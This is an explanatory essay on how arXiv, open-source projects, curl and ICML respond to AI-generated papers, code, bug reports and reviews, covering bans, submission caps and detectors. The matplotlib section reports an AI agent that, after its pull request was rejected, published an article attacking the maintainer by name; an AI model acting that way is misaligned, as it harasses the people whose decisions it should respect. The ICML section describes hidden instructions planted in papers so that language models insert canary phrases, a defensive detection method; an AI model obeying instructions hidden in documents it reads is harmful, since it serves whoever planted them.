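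The May 2026 ban is more precise. Thomas Dietterich, who chaired arXiv's computer science section, announced it on X. His examples of "incontrovertible evidence", quoted by 404 Media, include references to papers that don't exist and leftover chatbot remarks, such as an offer to change a summary. After the one-year ban, an author's new papers must first pass peer review elsewhere. According to CERN Courier (2026), arXiv typically lifts this condition after three such papers.

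arXiv's rule is mixed, because a ban requires both AI output and a failure to check it. arXiv uses a detection algorithm to find suspect papers, but bases the ban on evidence that anyone can verify. An author who used AI carefully is unlikely to be banned. Co-authors share responsibility if they agreed to be listed, though arXiv would not suspend a collaboration of thousands for one member's paper.

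Enforcement is a bigger problem. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) cites a study that found nearly 150,000 invented references in papers posted to four repositories in 2025. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity, points out that arXiv's staff must decide each case and answer appeals. If they pursue only a few, he says, authors have little reason to check their references.

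The rule also misses papers that are accurate but hardly worth reading. By October, arXiv was complaining about "thin papers of narrow scope" and about researchers who split one study into several papers. Moderators have to read a paper to find either fault, because neither has an obvious sign like an invented reference.

### Two papers a month

Since October 1, 2026, arXiv has let each person submit at most two papers per calendar month across all subjects. Boboris (2026) explains in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that before AI, there was a practical limit to how fast people could write papers, and moderators restrained the few who went well beyond it. That limit is gone, and arXiv calls the cap a "stopgap" while it improves its tools and decides what to expect of authors who use AI.

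Monthly submissions took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024. They then nearly doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. That month's submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets, about 22 for every 100 papers. Dietterich says that a fairly small share of authors send many poor papers and use up much of the moderators' time, which can delay everyone else's work by days or weeks.

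If a few authors cause the trouble, arXiv could restrict only them, argues Avasthi (2026), a critic of the cap. She lists people who lose out without having done anything wrong, such as a lab with three papers ready after two years' work, or a student posting the chapters of a thesis. Rejected papers count towards the limit, so one moderator's doubtful decision can cost an author half of the month's allowance. (Avasthi says that Claude organised her complaints into a draft, which she then revised. A ban on AI-written text might have excluded her article, although the argument is clearly hers.)

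The cap is also easy to get around because each paper counts only against the person who submits it. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects members of large collaborations to take turns submitting, and Avasthi notes that a paper mill, a business that sells dubious papers, can do the same.

Counting every author would close this gap but hurt more innocent people. Suppose six students each finish a joint paper with the same professor in the same month. Under the present rule, each student can submit their paper that month. If arXiv also counted the papers against the professor, four of the students would have to wait.

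Avasthi would prefer a faster route for papers that link their claims to data, code and version histories, with software checking whether the statistics follow from the data. This is provenance in the engineers' broad sense, so it doesn't matter whether AI helped. Someone who did the work can easily produce such a record, but faking one is harder. The approach suits laboratory and computational work better than philosophical arguments or short proofs, and AI agents may become good at faking the records.

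### What October's figures can show

arXiv received 42,152 submissions in October, another record, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 1,789 more than in September, a rise of 4.4%.

The cap didn't stop growth in its first month, but that doesn't show that it had no effect, because nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it. Submissions had been growing by an average of about 2.8% a month for two years. At that rate, October's total would have been about 41,500, only about 600 below the actual figure. October also has one more day than September, though both had 22 weekdays in 2026, and conference deadlines move papers from one month to another.

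If arXiv fully enforced the limit, October's papers came from at least 21,076 different submitters, so a few hundred accounts can't have produced most of them. Some people may have submitted on behalf of others, though.

The total is also the wrong measure of success, since arXiv mainly wanted to save moderators' time. To judge whether it did, one would need to know how many papers each person submitted before and after, how many papers moderators rejected, and how long authors waited.

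### Three rules in one invented month

The rules fail in different ways. For example, suppose a server has 900 careful authors who send one paper each and 50 who send four each, for a total of 1,100 sound papers. Another 50 people send 20 worthless AI-written papers each, or 1,000 in all. Half of the sound papers also involve AI.

| Rule | Sound papers that reach moderators, of 1,100 | Worthless papers that reach moderators, of 1,000 |
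| --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on AI-assisted papers, with perfect detection | 550 | 0 |
| Ban on authors after one visible trace, if 10% of worthless papers have one | 1,100 | About 120, from the next month |
| The same ban, if 1% have one | 1,100 | About 820, from the next month |
| Cap of two papers each | 1,000 | 100 |

Banning authors after a single trace works well against people who submit many papers. If each worthless paper has a 10% chance of containing an invented reference, someone who submits 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one such reference. But if better models reduce the chance to 1%, more than four in five of these people would avoid a ban. Both estimates assume that arXiv checks every paper, which Richardson doubts it can. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier that detection tools have a "short useful lifetime" because AI changes and users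 adapt.

The cap doesn't depend on traces, so it won't weaken if better models leave fewer of them. But anyone who finds nine others willing to click "submit" can still send all 20 papers.

### Rules for AI-written code

Open-source projects publish their code and let outsiders propose changes through pull requests. A maintainer, often a volunteer, reviews each request before adding the change to the project.

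Some projects refuse AI-written code altogether. Gentoo, a version of Linux, banned it in 2024 over concerns about copyright, quality and ethics. QEMU, which lets one computer imitate another, followed in 2025 because its contributors must certify that they have the legal right to submit their code, and its developers thought nobody could safely certify that for AI output. Testing whether the code works would not resolve that concern.

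Others accept AI-assisted work if a person answers for it. Fedora, another version of Linux, adopted such a policy in 2025, which also asks contributors to disclose substantial AI use. Wagtail, a project that makes software for building websites, lets contributors use the tools they prefer, but warns in its *Guidance for AI-led contributions* that the rules may become stricter.

A third group reserves certain tasks for people. Many projects label easy tasks "good first issue" to attract newcomers. UltraPlot, a plotting library, welcomes AI tools elsewhere but wants people to solve these tasks themselves. The Carpentries, an organisation that teaches coding, rejects AI solutions to these tasks in its *Generative AI Contributions Policy* because an AI tool can't benefit from the chance to learn.

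### The matplotlib incident

A task of this sort led to a dispute in February 2026. Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the widely used Python charting library Matplotlib, had found a small way to speed it up and written it up as a good first issue. On February 10, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun, which ran on the agent software OpenClaw, submitted the change.

*First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026), the agent's own account, describes a script that replaced one function in 52 places across 20 files. Automated tests failed almost immediately because the replacement didn't work for every shape of data. Shambaugh closed the request, explaining that the contributor was an AI agent, according to its website, and that the project had meant the task for people.

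The agent then published an article attacking Shambaugh by name. It accused him of gatekeeping and complained that he had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors", as quoted by 404 Media. It also posted a link under the closed request with the slogan "Judge the code, not the coder." The agent later apologized, but it kept submitting code to other projects, according to Willison (2026).

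Nobody could tell at the time how far the agent had acted alone. Willison thought the attack was the sort of thing an OpenClaw agent might do, but noted that its owner could easily have told it to. The anonymous operator later contacted Shambaugh. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh argues that it matters little whether the agent acted alone, since either way one person with a hundred agents could harass thousands of people without being traced. He is right about the danger, but the distinction matters for blame and prevention. If the owner ordered the attack, it was ordinary harassment with a new tool; otherwise, the owner's mistake was leaving the agent unsupervised.

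About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side. The news site Ars Technica then published an article about the affair that included quotes from him that AI had invented, and later withdrew it.

### What a quality test would have missed

"Judge the code, not the coder" sums up the case for consequence rules. It is good advice in most of engineering, but following it here would have defeated the purpose of the task. Shambaugh says he spent longer describing the improvement and measuring its benefit than he would have needed to make the change himself. He did it so that a beginner could learn where mistakes would do little harm. Even perfect code from an agent would have taken that opportunity away.

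Refusal by origin also saved reviewers' time. The maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile and too dependent on the machine, so they would not have merged the code anyway. A commenter under Shambaugh's post suggested that he could have avoided the row by rejecting it for that reason. But the maintainers reached this conclusion only after more discussion, whereas Shambaugh could see from the website that the contributor was an agent. (The commenter has a point about the beginner, who would also have worked on a change that nobody wanted. She would at least have received some advice.)

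The value of the time a ban saves depends on the quality of AI code. Suppose agents send a project 90 changes a month, of which nine are useful. Judging each change takes 20 minutes, or 30 hours a month, while refusing each by origin takes one minute, or an hour and a half a month. The ban therefore saves maintainers 28.5 hours, but the project loses nine useful changes. This is worthwhile if the maintainers could make those changes themselves in less than about three hours each. If 60 of the 90 were useful, that limit would fall to under half an hour each, and a ban would be much harder to justify. Better agents therefore weaken this argument, but not the argument about beginners.

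### Bug reports to curl

The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, have received both kinds of AI work. They used to pay people who reported security flaws. In 2025, their lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, complained of long, confident AI-written reports about flaws that didn't exist. Fewer than one in 20 of that year's reports described a real vulnerability, and somebody had to investigate the rest.

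In September 2025 the researcher Joshua Rogers sent the project a long list of possible problems he had found with AI tools. The list led to about 50 fixes, mostly for minor bugs, and Stenberg praised it. A ban on AI reports would have spared the project many bad reports, but it would also have missed these fixes.

Curl instead asked reporters to declare their use of AI, so that its team could question them more closely, and banned people who sent junk. When that wasn't enough, it stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. Like arXiv's cap, this affected everyone, including honest researchers who had earned the money. But it reduced the incentive to send junk without limiting the number of reports, so someone who found ten real bugs could still report all ten.

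### Why origin bans need detectors

Shambaugh could apply his rule because the agent's website disclosed that it was an AI. An agent that used an ordinary name and didn't disclose this might have got through. Disclosure rules have the same weakness. ICLR, a large machine learning conference, rejects papers for extensive, undisclosed use of language models, but it has to rely on AI detectors to find them unless the text carries a watermark and the conference has access to the key.

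Early detectors mislabelled the writing of some groups of people much more often than that of others. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 human-written essays from an English test for foreign students. On average, the detectors labelled 61% of these essays AI-generated, but they made few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. Many detectors of the time looked for predictable wording, and people with a smaller vocabulary write more predictably. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the word choice in the test essays, the share labelled AI-generated fell to about 12%.

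The best detectors have improved a lot since then. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors and an open-source one on nearly 2,000 human-written passages and AI versions of them. The best, Pangram, could keep its false positive rate to 0.5% or less and still catch most AI text, but the open-source detector wrongly flagged a large share of the human passages. The general claim that AI detectors don't work is therefore out of date, though it is still true of some products. People can also be good at detecting AI text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked five people who often use AI for writing to judge 300 articles, and the majority verdict was wrong only once. However, most gatekeepers don't have enough people to assign five careful readers to each item.

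Even a low error rate hurts many people when a gatekeeper checks every submission. If a journal receives 5,000 honest submissions and its detector has a false positive rate of 1%, the detector would wrongly flag 50 of them. At 0.5%, it would wrongly flag 25. If AI wrote only 50 other submissions, at least half of the 1% detector's flags would be wrong.

The risk of a false accusation also grows over a career. At 1% per paper, someone who submits 20 honest papers has an 18% chance of at least one false accusation, if the errors are independent. But they may not be independent, since a detector may repeatedly flag someone whose style triggers it and never flag most of their colleagues.

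A detector also can't distinguish permitted from forbidden uses of AI. A positive result on an arXiv paper might mean only that a physicist had a language model improve her English, which arXiv allows if she reports it.

### A conference that enforced its ban

In 2026, the machine learning conference ICML enforced a ban on AI use by some of its peer reviewers without relying on a general detector. It assigned these reviewers to a policy that prohibited language models, while the rest could use them to understand papers and polish their reviews. Nobody who strongly preferred the permissive policy had to follow the strict one.

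The organisers hid instructions in each paper for a language model to include two particular phrases in any review it wrote. People would not normally see the instructions, but a model would read them. The organisers drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of picking any given pair was less than one in ten billion. If both phrases appeared in a review, the reviewer had almost certainly given the paper to a language model. A person then checked each case, partly to make sure the reviewer hadn't just noticed the hidden text and mentioned it.

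Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, report the results:

- The check caught 795 reviews, about 1% of all reviews, by 506 people who had agreed not to use language models.
- ICML deleted those reviews. It also removed 51 reviewers from the pool because more than half of their reviews had broken the rule.
- It rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because the author who had to review in return for submitting them had broken the rule. This affected 398 reviewers.

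The organisers put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review under the strict policy at one in 10,000. A detector with a 1% false positive rate would wrongly flag about 100 of every 10,000 honest reviews.

The tradeoff is that the method misses many cases. In tests, most models followed the hidden instructions more than 80% of the time, but a reviewer could remove the instructions or rewrite the model's output. The trick was also public for almost the whole review period. Agarwal and colleagues say it may catch only the most careless reviewers. arXiv couldn't easily copy the method because its authors don't start from a document that arXiv has given them.

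ICML's rule concerned only origin. Agarwal and colleagues say they didn't judge the quality of the flagged reviews or the reviewers' intentions, and some of those reviews may have been good. ICML's *LLM Policy* gives a reason for the rule: some authors don't want anyone to feed their unpublished papers to a language model. The reviewers had also promised to follow the rule, so ICML didn't need to show that breaking that promise had made a review worse.

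The penalty is harder to defend than the rule. When ICML rejected a paper because of one author's conduct as a reviewer, it also punished the co-authors, many of whom probably knew nothing about the review.
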